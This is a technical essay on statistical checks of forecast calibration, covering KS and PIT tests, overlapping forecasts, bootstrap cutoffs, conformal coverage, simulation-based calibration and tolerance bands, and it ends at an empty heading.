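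If the outcomes are independent, the variance of a share is approximately 1 − (m/n)²/3 times the binomial variance when m is no larger than n, and 2n/(3m) times the binomial variance when m is larger. With a one-year window and a one-year test period, the factor is two thirds, and the KS test at the usual cutoff rejects about 1% of the time. With a four-year test period, it practically never rejects. The check is then nearly useless for finding small errors, although a sudden change in the distribution can still show up before the window has adjusted.

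### Forecasts several steps ahead

Forecasts made h steps ahead overlap. For example, a forecast issued in January for the following January and one issued in February for the following February share eleven months of shocks. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, therefore use a definition of calibration that requires each PIT value to be uniform given the PIT values from at least h steps earlier. PIT values less than h steps apart can be dependent even if every forecast is correct.

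One-step forecasts can also have dependent PIT values. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) point out in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that if each forecast matches the distribution of the outcome given that forecast, but not given the earlier forecasts and outcomes as well, the PIT values are uniform, though they may be dependent.

Overlap can have a large effect. Suppose a monthly series is a random walk with normal steps, and a forecaster issues the correct distribution twelve months ahead. Forecast errors j months apart have correlation 1 − j/12, so neighbouring errors have correlation 0.92. In a long series, the standard error of the share of outcomes below the forecast median is about 3.0 times the binomial value, and that of the 90% intervals' coverage is about 2.4 times the binomial value. The gap at the median alone exceeds the KS cutoff in 36%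 of samples. Grob and colleagues' longest evaluation period, for US inflation, has 470 monthly forecasts. With this much overlap, 470 forecasts would contain about as much information on the share below the median as 53 independent ones.

### Testing for dependence

Dependence beyond what the horizon explains is a fault in the forecasts, because the forecaster could have used earlier errors to improve later forecasts. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* checks for it with two standard tests.

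The Ljung–Box test uses the autocorrelations of the PIT values, where r(k) is the correlation between values k steps apart. With K lags the statistic is

Q = n(n+2) Σ r(k)²/(n−k), for k = 1 to K,

which in large samples follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom if the values are independent. The paper uses lags one to four, for which the 5% cutoff is 9.5. If 200 PIT values have r(1) = 0.20 and no correlation at the other lags, Q is 8.1 and the test does not reject. With only the first lag the cutoff is 3.8, and the test rejects clearly. An analyst should therefore choose few lags, and choose them in advance.

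The Berkowitz test, from 2001, checks calibration and independence together. It converts each PIT value to ζ = Φ⁻¹(u), which is standard normal if u is uniform, and fits the model

ζ(t) − μ = ρ(ζ(t−1) − μ) + noise.

*Neural Lévy SDE for State–Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025) describes the last step as a likelihood-ratio test of mean, variance and serial correlation. If one-step forecasts are calibrated, μ = 0, ρ = 0 and the noise has variance 1. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting these three parameters then follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the 5% cutoff is 7.8. For the narrow forecaster, this test needs about 80 independent outcomes for an even chance of rejection, while the KS test on the raw PIT values needs several hundred. The likelihood-ratio test misses errors that leave the mean, variance and first autocorrelation of ζ unchanged,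 such as some kinds of skewness. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* adds the Doornik–Hansen test for skewness and heavy or light tails.

Both tests can also miss changing volatility. If the forecaster does not account for calm and turbulent periods, large errors cluster but their signs do not, so the PIT values can be uncorrelated. The folded PIT values are then correlated, and a Ljung–Box test on them can detect this.

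For forecasts h steps ahead, nonzero autocorrelations at the first h − 1 lags are not evidence against the forecasts. Overlap between the forecast periods also makes the autocorrelations at later lags noisier, so the chi-squared cutoffs are wrong there too.

### Corrections for overlap and serial dependence

A coverage table needs only a corrected standard error:

√( p(1−p)/n · (1 + 2 Σ r(j)) ), for j = 1 to h − 1,

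where r(j) is now the correlation between the inside-or-outside indicators of outcomes j steps apart. For 470 twelve-month forecasts of the random walk, this raises the standard error at nominal 90% from 1.4 to 3.4 points. Estimating r(j) from the data adds noise, especially in short series.

Another approach is to split the forecasts into h subsequences, each containing every h-th forecast. Forecasts within a subsequence do not overlap, so a correct forecaster's PIT values are independent there and the usual tests apply. The analyst can test each subsequence at the 5%/h level, but with 470 forecasts and h = 12, each has only about 39 values.

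Grob and colleagues combine the subsequences with e-values, following a 2023 method by Arnold and colleagues. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%. For each new PIT value, the method fits a beta distribution to the earlier PIT values in the same subsequence and evaluates its density at the new value, then multiplies these densities together as outcomes arrive. The average of the h products is still an e-value, however the subsequences depend on each other.

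For one-step forecasts, the 5% guarantee holds even if the analyst checks the product after every outcome and stops when it reaches 20. A KS test repeated every month has no such guarantee, because the chance of at least one false rejection grows with each test. For longer horizons, continuous monitoring requires a higher threshold. The rule averages the highest value each product has reached so far and compares that average with 20·e·ln(h), which is about 135 for h = 12.

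In their application, the Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast inflation jointly with other economic series, were overconfident. The evidence of overconfidence accumulated mainly during the global financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic rise in inflation in the euro area. A test on the full period can miss such episodes if errors in different periods cancel out.

Chandy and colleagues use a block bootstrap that corrects for both fitted parameters and serial dependence. It draws blocks of consecutive observations, each about n^(1/3) long, and joins them into a new series of the original length. It then refits the distribution to each new series, recomputes the gaps, and subtracts the average gap that resampling creates. The p-value is the share of bootstrap distances above the observed one.

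They tested the method on series with normal outcomes in which each value depended on the previous one. With 100 observations and a nominal level of 5%, it rejected 5.8% of correct models when the correlation between neighbouring values was 0.38, 7.3% when the correlation was 0.71, and 17% when it was 0.92. With 800 observations and a correlation of 0.92, it still rejected 12%. Neighbouring twelve-month-ahead errors in the random walk also have a correlation of about 0.92. Blocks of ten observations are too short to reproduce this dependence, since values ten steps apart in the test series still have a correlation of 0.45.

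### Simulating the cutoff

Zeimbekakis, Schifano and Yan (2024), in *On Misuses of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Test for One-Sample Goodness-of-Fit*, find that researchers often apply the KS test to dependent, discrete or rounded data and to distributions with estimated parameters. An analyst can handle all of these cases by simulating data from a model treated as true, running the whole check on the simulated data, and seeing how large the distance gets.

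1. Run the check on the real data, with all its fitting, cross-validation, windows and horizons, and record the KS distance.
2. Treat the fitted model as the truth and simulate a complete data set from it, with the same size, inputs and time order as the real one.
3. Repeat the whole of step 1 on the simulated data, including the fitting, and record the distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
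5. Use the 95th percentile of the simulated distances as the cutoff. For a p-value, add one to the number of simulated distances at least as large as the real one, and divide by the number of simulations plus one.

The same runs give limits for every row of a coverage table, such as the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of simulated coverage. The most damaging mistake is to skip the refitting in step 3. For a fitted normal distribution, skipping it brings back the cutoff of 1.36/√n.

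Known cases are a good test of the code. For independent normal outcomes and 252 PIT values, the simulation should give approximately these cutoffs:

| Procedure | Simulated 5% cutoff | False alarms at the usual cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast fixed in advance | 0.085 | 5% |
| Normal distribution fitted to the same 252 outcomes | 0.056 | about 0.01% |
| One shared reference sample of 252 | 0.12 | 31% |
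| Rolling window of 252 | 0.07 | about 1% |

With 1,000 simulations, a p-value near 5% has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a borderline result needs more runs.

In a Bayesian analysis, step 2 can draw a new parameter vector from the posterior for each simulated data set. Shen (2025), in *Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value*, proves that the resulting p-values become uniform in large samples if the model is correct. In simulations with gamma-distributed data and reasonable priors, the p-values were close to uniform even with 10 observations. When the prior was badly placed and the KS distance used posterior means as the fitted parameters, the p-values were too small in small samples. Using maximum-likelihood estimates in the KS distance instead avoided this.

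The cutoff is accurate only if the model that generates the simulated data is accurate, and dependence is the feature most easily left out of that model. Chandy and colleagues tested whether daily S&P 500 returns from 2020 to 2023 follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Two bootstrap methods that ignore serial dependence gave p-values of 0.014 and 0.022. A method that simulates a linear time-series model gave 0.019, but that model does not reproduce the clustering of volatile days. The block bootstrap, which needs no model of the dependence, gave 0.061.

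## Running the checks inside a simulation study

A researcher who simulates the data knows the true distribution and can draw as many test outcomes as the computer allows, so a shortage of outcomes doesn't limit the checks as it does with real data. But it is easy to overestimate how much information the PIT values contain. A study with 200 fitted models and 1,000 test outcomes for each has 200,000 PIT values, which carry far less information than 200,000 independent ones.

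### Replicates and test points

A simulation study of forecasts has two layers. Each replicate produces one fitted model, and each fitted model makes forecasts for many test points.

1. Draw a training set from the true distribution.
2. Fit the model, with every step a user would take, such as tuning and random initialisation.
3. Draw m test points that had no part in the fitting, and compute their PIT values.
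4. Repeat the first three steps R times, with new random numbers each time.

Haußmann and colleagues define predictive coverage as a probability taken jointly over the training set, the randomness of the training algorithm and a fresh test point. A coverage test therefore assesses the whole pipeline from data to interval. If the researcher tunes the model once and reuses the settings in every replicate, the study leaves out the variation that tuning causes. In multiclosure tests, particle physicists generate many synthetic data sets from a known reference model and repeat the entire fit on each.

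The researcher can then either pool all R × m PIT values and compute one KS distance, or compute a distance in each replicate and average the R results. The two methods can give very different values for the same forecasts.

### Ten training points and a normal forecast

Suppose each replicate draws ten training points from N(μ, 1), and the forecaster knows that the variance is 1 but estimates μ by the sample mean x̄. The error d = x̄ − μ has variance 0.1, so the difference between a new outcome and x̄ has variance 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The forecast N(x̄, 1.1) accounts for both the noise in the outcome and the error in x̄. Over replicates, its PIT values are exactly uniform, its coverage is correct at every level, and the pooled KS distance tends to 0 as replicates accumulate.

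Within one replicate d is fixed, and the forecast is off-centre by that amount. A test outcome falls at or below the forecast u-quantile with probability

Φ(d + √1.1 · z),

where z is the standard normal quantile of u. The largest gap between this probability and u is the distance that the replicate's KS distance approaches as test points are added. The table gives it for several values of d, together with the true coverage of the 95% interval. The last two columns do the same for a forecaster who issues N(x̄, 1) and so ignores the error in x̄.

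| Error in the training mean, d | KS distance, N(x̄, 1.1) | 95% coverage, N(x̄, 1.1) | KS distance, N(x̄, 1) | 95% coverage, N(x̄, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 96.0% | 0 | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 95.9% | 0.040 | 94.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.118 | 95.1% | 0.119 | 94.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.231 | 92.3% | 0.236 | 90.8% |
| Average over replicates | 0.101 | 95.0% | 0.100 | 93.8% |

The exactly calibrated forecaster has an average distance of about 0.10, which only more training data will lower, however many test points are used. For n training points the average is roughly 0.32/√n, so reaching 0.01 takes about 1,000 training points. Running a KS test separately in each replicate doesn't solve this, because with 1,000 test points the cutoff is 0.043, and the long-run distance is above that in three out of four replicates.

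The too-narrow forecaster also averages 0.10 to two decimals, and is slightly ahead. Its fault shows up in the pooled results, where the 95% intervals cover 93.8% of outcomes, the 90% intervals cover 88.3%, and the KS distance is 0.012. The cutoff for a KS test falls that low only with about 14,000 independent PIT values. The expected log score ranks the two forecasters correctly, but by a margin of only 0.002.

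### Why pooling and averaging disagree

When every replicate has the same number of test points, averaging coverage over replicates gives the same result as pooling the points. The average KS distance, however, is never smaller than the pooled one, because each distance is the maximum absolute value of a gap curve. If forecasts run too high in one replicate and too low in the next, the gap curves can cancel when pooled, but the distances are both positive and cannot cancel when averaged.

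Both distances are valid, but they measure different things. The pooled distance shows whether the method allows correctly for the variation between training sets. The average distance measures how miscalibrated a user with a single training set should expect the predictions to be, and it combines faults of the method with the estimation error that any method has at that sample size. It also includes chance variation from the test points, which alone gives an average distance of 0.19 with 20 test points per replicate and 0.03 with 1,000.

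Readers need a reference value to interpret an average KS distance. In the example, the reference value is 0.101, the average distance for a method that does everything right with ten training points. A paper that reports an average KS distance of 0.10 and calls the method slightly miscalibrated has left out this comparison.

### Standard errors when test points share a fit

Test points from one replicate share its error. Let τ be the standard deviation, over replicates, of the true share inside the range being checked. The pooled share then has variance

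τ²/R + (p(1−p) − τ²)/(R·m).

The second term shrinks as m grows, but the first depends only on the number of replicates. The table gives the formula's values, in percentage points, for the calibrated forecaster N(x̄, 1.1) with 200 replicates of 1,000 test points.

| Share checked | Standard deviation between replicates, τ | Standard error of the pooled share | Binomial standard error for 200,000 outcomes |
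|---|---|---|---|
| Below the forecast median | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Inside the 50% interval | 2.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Inside the 90% interval | 2.2 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Inside the 95% interval | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The share below the median is affected most, because an off-centre forecast shifts it directly. Central coverage changes much less, since the interval gains back on one side most of the coverage it loses on the other. The 200,000 test points estimate the share below the median about as precisely as 3,400 independent points would.

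A KS test on the pooled values will usually reject a perfect forecaster. The cutoff for 200,000 independent values is 0.0030, but the gap at the median alone has a standard deviation of 0.0086, so it exceeds the cutoff in 72% of such studies.

In practice the researcher doesn't know τ and doesn't need it. The standard error comes from the replicates themselves:

standard error = s/√R,

where s is the standard deviation of the R replicate shares. This holds whatever the dependence within a replicate. When two methods use the same training sets, the same formula applied to the difference in their shares gives a standard error for the comparison, usually a smaller one.

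For the pooled KS distance, a bootstrap over replicates gives a usable cutoff.

1. Compute the pooled gap curve, Ĝ(u) − u.
2. Draw R replicates with replacement, keep the test points of each together, and compute the gap curve of the new pool.
3. Subtract the original gap curve and record the largest absolute difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times and take the 95th percentile.

In the example, the result should be near 0.017, more than five times the usual cutoff. A simpler option is to use one test point from each replicate. The values are then independent and the usual cutoff applies, but the test is weak with only 200 values.

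Adding replicates reduces the standard error more than adding test points. With the same 200,000 outcomes arranged as 2,000 replicates of 100 test points, the standard error of the share below the median falls from 0.86 to 0.29 percentage points. If one fit takes as long as evaluating c test points, then for a fixed computing budget the best number of test points per replicate is about m = √(c·(p(1−p) − τ²))/τ. For c = 100, this is 40 for the share below the median and about 140 for 90% coverage. When the forecast has a formula, the researcher can do without test points, because the true coverage of an interval from a to b is H(b) − H(a), where H is the true CDF.

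### Coverage over all calibration sets and for one

Conformal prediction methods turn any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. The split version fits the model on one part of the data and computes a score, such as the absolute error, for each of n further points called the calibration set. It takes the k-th smallest score, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up, and predicts that a new outcome will lie within that distance of the model's prediction. If the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. The interval then contains the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α, however bad the model is.

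This probability averages over calibration sets. For one set, coverage is the chance that a new score falls below the chosen threshold, which varies from set to set. Transforming the scores by their CDF makes them uniform, so the coverage is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers and has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give its standard deviation as √(α(1−α)/(n+2)) when (1−α)(n+1) is a whole number.

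With 99 calibration points and nominal 90% coverage, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is 3.0 points. About 6% of calibration sets give intervals that cover less than 85% of outcomes, and a user who draws one of them will have poor intervals for as long as they use it. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only mean coverage, while the lower tail of the distribution determines how often a bad calibration set occurs. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove an upper bound, e^(−2nΔ²), on the chance that coverage falls Δ or more below nominal. For a 5-point shortfall the bound is 61%, so the exact beta probability of about 6% is much more informative.

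A simulation that reports only average coverage would show 90.0% and hide all of this, but the spread of the replicate coverages shows it if each replicate has enough test points. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of observed coverage for a finite batch of test points that share one calibration set. This distribution is wider than the beta distribution when the batch is small. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) notes that with a million or more test points, the binomial part of the spread is negligible and only the beta part remains.

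The average over replicates has its own standard error. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives it as

√( l(n+1−l)(n+m+1) / (m·R·(n+1)²(n+2)) ),

where l is α(n+1) rounded down. For 99 calibration points, 1,000 test points and 100 replicates this is 0.31 points, against a binomial figure of 0.09. Unlimited test points would lower it only to 0.30, whereas doubling the replicates lowers it to 0.22.

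Fresh replicates are impossible with real data, so the same tutorial repeatedly shuffles one set of scores into calibration and test parts. This is a good check for bugs, but if the scores have no ties, the result depends only on the shuffles, not on the data. Shuffling also mixes early and late observations, so the check cannot detect a drift that would ruin the coverage in use.

### The Gaussian-process benchmarks

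Pion and Vazquez compare Gaussian-process methods on six standard test functions with two to six inputs, using 4,000 test points and 100 repetitions per function. In each repetition they draw 20 training points per input dimension and fit the process by maximum likelihood. Two of their methods recalibrate the process using leave-one-out errors. CPS-GP is a conformal method that builds a whole predictive distribution from the ranks of these errors. BCR-GP keeps the process's mean and fits a bell-shaped distribution with adjustable tails to the errors. The table uses the version of BCR-GP with a tolerance of 0.1.

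| Function | 90% coverage, plain | 90% coverage, CPS-GP | 90% coverage, BCR-GP | KS, plain | KS, CPS-GP | KS, BCR-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 85% | 87% | 89% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ackley | 90% | 87% | 92% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Hartman, 3 inputs | 93% | 89% | 92% | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dixon–Price | 87% | 87% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rosenbrock | 85% | 86% | 89% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
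| Branin | 100% | 90% | 94% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Average | 90.0% | 87.7% | 91.0% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average absolute coverage error | 4.3 points | 2.3 points | 1.7 points | | | |

BCR-GP has the smallest average absolute coverage error over the six functions, and the plain process has the largest. Average coverage ranks them differently, with the plain process perfect and both recalibrated versions worse, because positive and negative errors cancel. The plain process's coverage ranges from 85% to 100%, and its excess on the Branin and Hartman functions happens to offset its shortfall on three others.

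Each KS figure is an average over repetitions with 4,000 test points each. Chance variation in the test points accounts for only about 0.014, so nearly all of each figure is a real difference between forecasts and outcomes for a given training set. The training set alone can produce distances this large. In another experiment, on a six-input Hartmann function, CPS-GP took its kernel parameters from a separate data set, which satisfies the conditions of the conformal guarantee. Coverage averaged over repetitions matched the nominal levels, but the average KS distance was still 0.14 with 30 training points, 0.09 with 60 and 0.07 with 120.

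That is about what the theory predicts. A distribution built from the ranks of n independent errors has an average KS distance of roughly 0.15, 0.11 and 0.08 at these three sizes, for the same reason that n independent uniform values do. The leave-one-out errors here are dependent, so the agreement can only be approximate. Pion and Vazquez state that CPS-GP guarantees uniform PIT values on average over data sets, not for each data set.

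### Averages over scenarios

Most simulation studies vary the sample size, the noise or the true parameters. An overall average can hide miscalibration in individual scenarios, as the benchmarks above show, so each scenario needs its own row in the table. If a summary is unavoidable, the average absolute error is better than the plain average, in which errors of opposite sign can cancel.

*RECAP* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate confidence regions for the parameters of a simulator, estimates coverage at twelve well-separated points in a 35-dimensional parameter space, using 144 independent observations at each, and reports the mean absolute error over the twelve. Its method had the smallest error of those that do not run new simulations at every tested parameter, and a parametric bootstrap had far too low coverage. At nominal 90%, 144 observations give a standard error of 2.5 percentage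 points, so even a method with exact coverage would have a mean absolute error of about 2 points. Differences between methods smaller than that mean little.

### Failed fits

Some fits don't converge, and many programs drop those replicates without warning. These failures are rarely random and tend to come from difficult training sets, for which the forecasts would also have been worst.

Suppose the software in the ten-point example crashed in the 10% of replicates where x̄ was farthest from μ. Over the surviving replicates, the too-narrow forecaster's 95% coverage would rise from 93.8% to 94.3% and its average KS distance would fall from 0.100 to 0.083, even though the method had not improved.

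If a share f of the replicates failed and coverage in the rest is c, coverage over all of them is between (1−f)c and (1−f)c + f. With 10 failures in 200 replicates and 95.0% coverage in the others, coverage over all 200 could be from 90.3% to 95.3%. That range is wider than most differences discussed in simulation papers.

A user whose fit fails will respond, for example by trying new starting values or falling back on a simpler model. The cleanest solution is to program that response into the replicate, so that every method returns a forecast for every training set. Where this is impossible, a comparison of two methods should use only the replicates in which both succeeded, and report how often each failed. Otherwise a method that fails on hard data sets is evaluated on easier ones than its competitor.

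### Bias and width that offset each other

As Haußmann and colleagues warn, a method can have correct coverage and still be biased, like the forecaster who issued N(0.5, 1.118²) for outcomes from N(0, 1). Shrinkage methods can behave this way because they pull estimates towards a common value and may also overstate the variance.

A simulation can separate bias from errors in width because the truth is known. The bias is the average of forecast centre minus true centre over replicates. The ratio of the average forecast variance to the mean squared forecast error shows whether the width is right. The mean PIT value also detects the bias and needs no extra computation. For the forecast N(0.5, 1.118²), it is 0.37 instead of 0.50, a difference of more than four standard errors with one test point in each of 100 replicates.

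### Data drawn from the fitted model

In some studies the forecasts pass the checks because the data came from the model under test. The simplest case is a coding error. If the program in the ten-point example draws its test outcomes from N(x̄, 1) instead of N(μ, 1), the forecast N(x̄, 1) is the true distribution in every replicate. All the KS distances then tend to 0 and the 95% intervals have exactly 95% coverage, although the method's true coverage is 93.8%.

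If a simulation study draws its data from the same family of distributions that the method assumes, the results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it works on data with heavier tails or uneven noise. At least one scenario should break the assumptions in a way the intended application might.

*Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* examines a related shortcut, used when a calibration statistic has no known target value. Analysts simulate errors from the model's claimed standard deviations and compute the target from those errors. To do this they must assume an error distribution, because the true one is usually unknown. The paper finds that for some popular statistics the target depends too strongly on this assumption to be useful. It recommends simulating with a normal distribution and again with a heavy-tailed Student's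 t of the same variance, and abandoning the statistic if the two targets differ by more than their statistical uncertainty. The paper used nine published data sets of predicted physical and chemical properties, and none had an error distribution close to normal.

Coverage also depends on the shape of the error distribution. If a forecaster issues normal distributions with the correct mean and standard deviation, but the errors follow a Student's t with five degrees of freedom, the 50% intervals cover 57.6%, the 90% intervals 91.3% and the 99% intervals 97.9%. A simulation with normal errors would show 50%, 90% and 99%.

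### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration, a widely used check, deliberately draws data from the model being fitted. It tests software that computes Bayesian posteriors, the distributions that describe what is known about a model's parameters given the data. Here the unknown quantity is a parameter, and the posterior serves as the forecast.

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data.
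2. Simulate a data set from the model with that value.
3. Run the software on the data to get M posterior draws.
4. Count how many draws are below the true value. This is its rank, from 0 to M.
5. Repeat many times and check that all M + 1 ranks are equally common.

If the software computes the posterior correctly, the rank of the true value among the posterior draws is uniform, because the true value and the draws all come from the same distribution given the data. Each replicate gives one rank per parameter, so the ranks for a given parameter need no correction for clustering. Because the ranks are discrete, the check needs a cutoff that allows for the finite number of draws, as the bands of Säilynoja and colleagues do.

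The method assumes that the model under study also generated the data, as *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) states. The method can find coding errors and poor approximations, but not a mismatch between the model and real data. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, therefore advise combining it with checks on the real data.

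The best-known error that the check misses is software that ignores the data and returns the prior. The true value and the "posterior" draws then all come from the prior, so they are exchangeable and every rank is equally likely. As with the climatological forecaster, the check passes, here on every parameter, even though the posterior is useless. Modrák and colleagues prove more generally that software that uses only part of the data can pass too.

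Their remedy is to rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters, and the likelihood of the whole data set is a good default. Suppose the software is given the same ten training points, with prior N(0, 1) for μ, and returns the prior instead of the posterior. The true μ still ranks above a given draw half the time, just as it would if the software were correct. But it has a higher likelihood than the draw 87% of the time, because it is the value that produced the data. A few dozen replicates are enough to detect the error.

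Modrák and colleagues tried this on a model with two correlated parameters and three observations. When the posterior equalled the prior, the likelihood-based ranks failed the check after a handful of simulations. When the software ignored one of the three observations, they failed after about 20. When it ignored one observation out of 20, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, because the wrong posterior was then close to the correct one. A posterior with the correct distribution for each parameter and no correlation between them passed the check for both parameters but failed it for the likelihood.

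In general, a wrong posterior passes when its errors cancel between data sets, as forecast errors can in pooled PIT values. Checks within groups of data sets would reveal the errors. Modrák and colleagues point out that reversing the order of the ranks in some of the data sets makes the errors add up instead, while still using every simulation.

*Coverage is not enough* (2026), a cosmology paper, points out that in models with many parameters, ranks of single parameters can miss errors in the joint posterior. It describes the TARP test, which checks coverage of regions centred on randomly chosen reference points in the parameter space. In *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling* (2026), the two methods with the smallest KS statistics for their ranks had joint coverage below nominal, while another method with a larger KS statistic had joint coverage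 closer to nominal.

The checks test calibration on average over the prior. With ten observations and the prior N(0, 1), the correct posterior's 90% interval for μ covers the true value 91.6% of the time when μ = 0, 85% when μ = 2 and 78% when μ = 3, and its average coverage over the prior is exactly 90%. To check coverage at extreme parameter values, a user can fix μ at each of those values and simulate data there.

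### What to report

A reader can judge a simulation study's calibration results if the paper gives the following.

- The distributions that generated the data, and whether the fitted model could represent each of them.
- The number of replicates, training points and test points, and which steps each replicate repeats, including tuning and random initialisation.
- Coverage at each nominal level and in each scenario, with misses below and above and a standard error computed between replicates.
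- The spread of coverage over replicates, for example its 5th and 95th percentiles, with enough test points per replicate for the spread to mean something.
- Whether a KS distance is pooled or averaged over replicates, and how many PIT values went into each distance.
- For an averaged distance, the value that an exactly calibrated method would have in the same design. For a pooled one, the cutoff and how it allows for shared fits.
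- The number of failed fits for each method and scenario, what the program did about them, and the range of coverage they leave open.
- Bias, average interval width and a proper score, since errors that offset each other in the coverage can show there.
- For simulation-based calibration, the prior, the number of posterior draws after thinning, and every quantity ranked, including at least one that depends on the data.

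## Deciding whether a deviation matters

A p-value measures how surprising the outcomes would be if the forecasts were exactly calibrated. Real forecasts never are, so whether a test rejects them depends as much on the number of outcomes as on the size of the miscalibration. A forecaster whose standard deviation is a sixth too small passes a binomial test of the 90% intervals two times in three when there are 50 outcomes, while a KS test on 50,000 outcomes usually rejects a forecaster whose miscalibration few users would notice.

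### Outcomes spread 3% wider than forecast

Valentin illustrates the problem with large samples using a forecast of N(0, 1) for outcomes that come from N(0, 1.03²). The 95% intervals cover 94.3% of outcomes, and the long-run KS distance is 0.007. The KS cutoff, 1.36/√n, is smaller than that distance once there are more than roughly 36,000 outcomes. For the temperature forecast N(18, 2²), an error of this size puts each end of the 90% interval 0.1 °C too close to the mean.

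Other tests reject this forecaster with far fewer outcomes. The table gives the approximate number of outcomes at which each 5% test starts to reject it more than half the time.

| Test | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Variance of the standardised forecast errors | 2,100 |
| Binomial test of the 95% row | 3,700 |
| KS test on folded PIT values | 9,000 |
| KS test on raw PIT values | 36,000 |

The first row follows from Valentin's approximation that the test statistic grows as ε√(2n), where ε is the relative error in spread. When ε = 0.001, the test begins to reject at about 1.9 million outcomes.

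Whether a forecast's standard deviation being 3% too small matters depends on how the forecast is used. Someone choosing a coat from a temperature forecast can ignore the error. But if a bank uses a normal forecast to set aside enough capital for a one-in-a-thousand loss, the same error means that losses will exceed that capital about 35% more often than the bank planned for.

An analyst can also ask beforehand whether a sample is large enough to reveal an error that would matter. For a test that sorts PIT values into N equal bins, Kipnis gives the approximate requirement

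n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)·√(2N) / ε²,

where ε is now the area between the PIT density and the flat line, and z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles for the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. With 20 bins, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, an error as large as that of the forecaster whose standard deviation is a sixth too small takes about 500 outcomes. The 3% error takes about 19,000.

### Tolerance bands

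A tolerance band replaces the hypothesis of exact calibration with the hypothesis that coverage is within an acceptable distance of nominal. Valentin suggests tolerances of one to five percentage points. If the forecasts are normal and correctly centred, coverage that is too low by these amounts corresponds to a forecast spread about 2% to 10% too small.

1. Choose the tolerance t before seeing the outcomes.
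2. For each nominal level λ, find the 2.5% quantile of a binomial distribution with n trials and probability λ − t, and the 97.5% quantile of one with probability λ + t.
3. Reject if the number of outcomes inside the intervals falls below the first quantile or above the second.

With 36,000 outcomes at nominal 95%, the ordinary test accepts coverage down to 94.8%, so it almost always rejects the forecaster with the 3% error. A tolerance of one percentage point lowers the limit to 93.8%, and that forecaster passes. The tolerance only slightly reduces the test's power to detect a serious fault. The forecaster whose standard deviation is a sixth too small has 95% intervals that cover 89.8% of outcomes, and with 500 outcomes the test with the tolerance still rejects it about nine times in ten.

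A fixed tolerance in percentage points is loose at high coverage levels. At the nominal 99% level, a tolerance of two percentage points allows the miss rate to triple, from 1% to 3%. An analyst who cares about rare misses can instead set the tolerance as a fraction of the nominal miss rate, but this requires more outcomes.

The analyst can add a tolerance t to the KS band around the coverage curve in the same way, accepting the forecasts if observed coverage is within 1.36/√n + t of nominal at every level. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, because the observed curve stays within 1.36/√n of the true curve in 95% of samples, and the true curve is by assumption within t of the diagonal. The forecaster with the 3% error has a largest coverage error of 1.4 points, near the 69% level, so with a two-point tolerance the test rejects its forecasts at most 5% of the time at every sample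 size.

Passing such a test does not establish that the error is within the tolerance. Valentin describes the method as equivalence testing, but in the standard form the null hypothesis is instead that the error exceeds the tolerance, and the data must refute it. With 100 outcomes at nominal 90% and a two-point tolerance, the analyst would have to reject the hypothesis that coverage is 88% or less, which takes 94 or more outcomes inside their intervals. A forecaster with exactly 90% coverage manages that only 12% of the time, and it takes about 1,550 outcomes to raise that chance to 80%. A regulator who wants evidence of safety should ask for this version, because a small sample then makes it harder for the forecaster to pass.

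### When a one-sided test is the wrong choice

Valentin's one-sided test rejects only forecasts that are too narrow. It accepts them if, at every level,

observed coverage ≥ λ − 1.22/√n − t.

Valentin also states a shorter rule that drops the term 1.22/√n and so makes no allowance for sampling variation. With 365 outcomes and a tolerance of two percentage points, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would fail this rule at the 50% level alone more than a fifth of the time.

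When a model fails the test, Valentin's remedy is to inflate all its predicted variances until it passes. This suits a robot near a cliff edge, where false confidence is much worse than excessive caution, but not a grid operator who pays for reserve power in proportion to the forecast spread. Any forecaster can pass by issuing extremely wide intervals, so the test also cannot be used to choose between models.

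A tolerance on interval coverage is a poor choice when one side of the distribution matters more than the other. Suppose a river forecast has the right spread but is 0.3 standard deviations too low. Its 90% intervals cover 88.5% of outcomes, which is within a two-percentage-point tolerance. But the river rises above the upper end of the interval 8.9% of the time instead of 5%, and a flood planner uses the upper end.

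### A year of temperature forecasts

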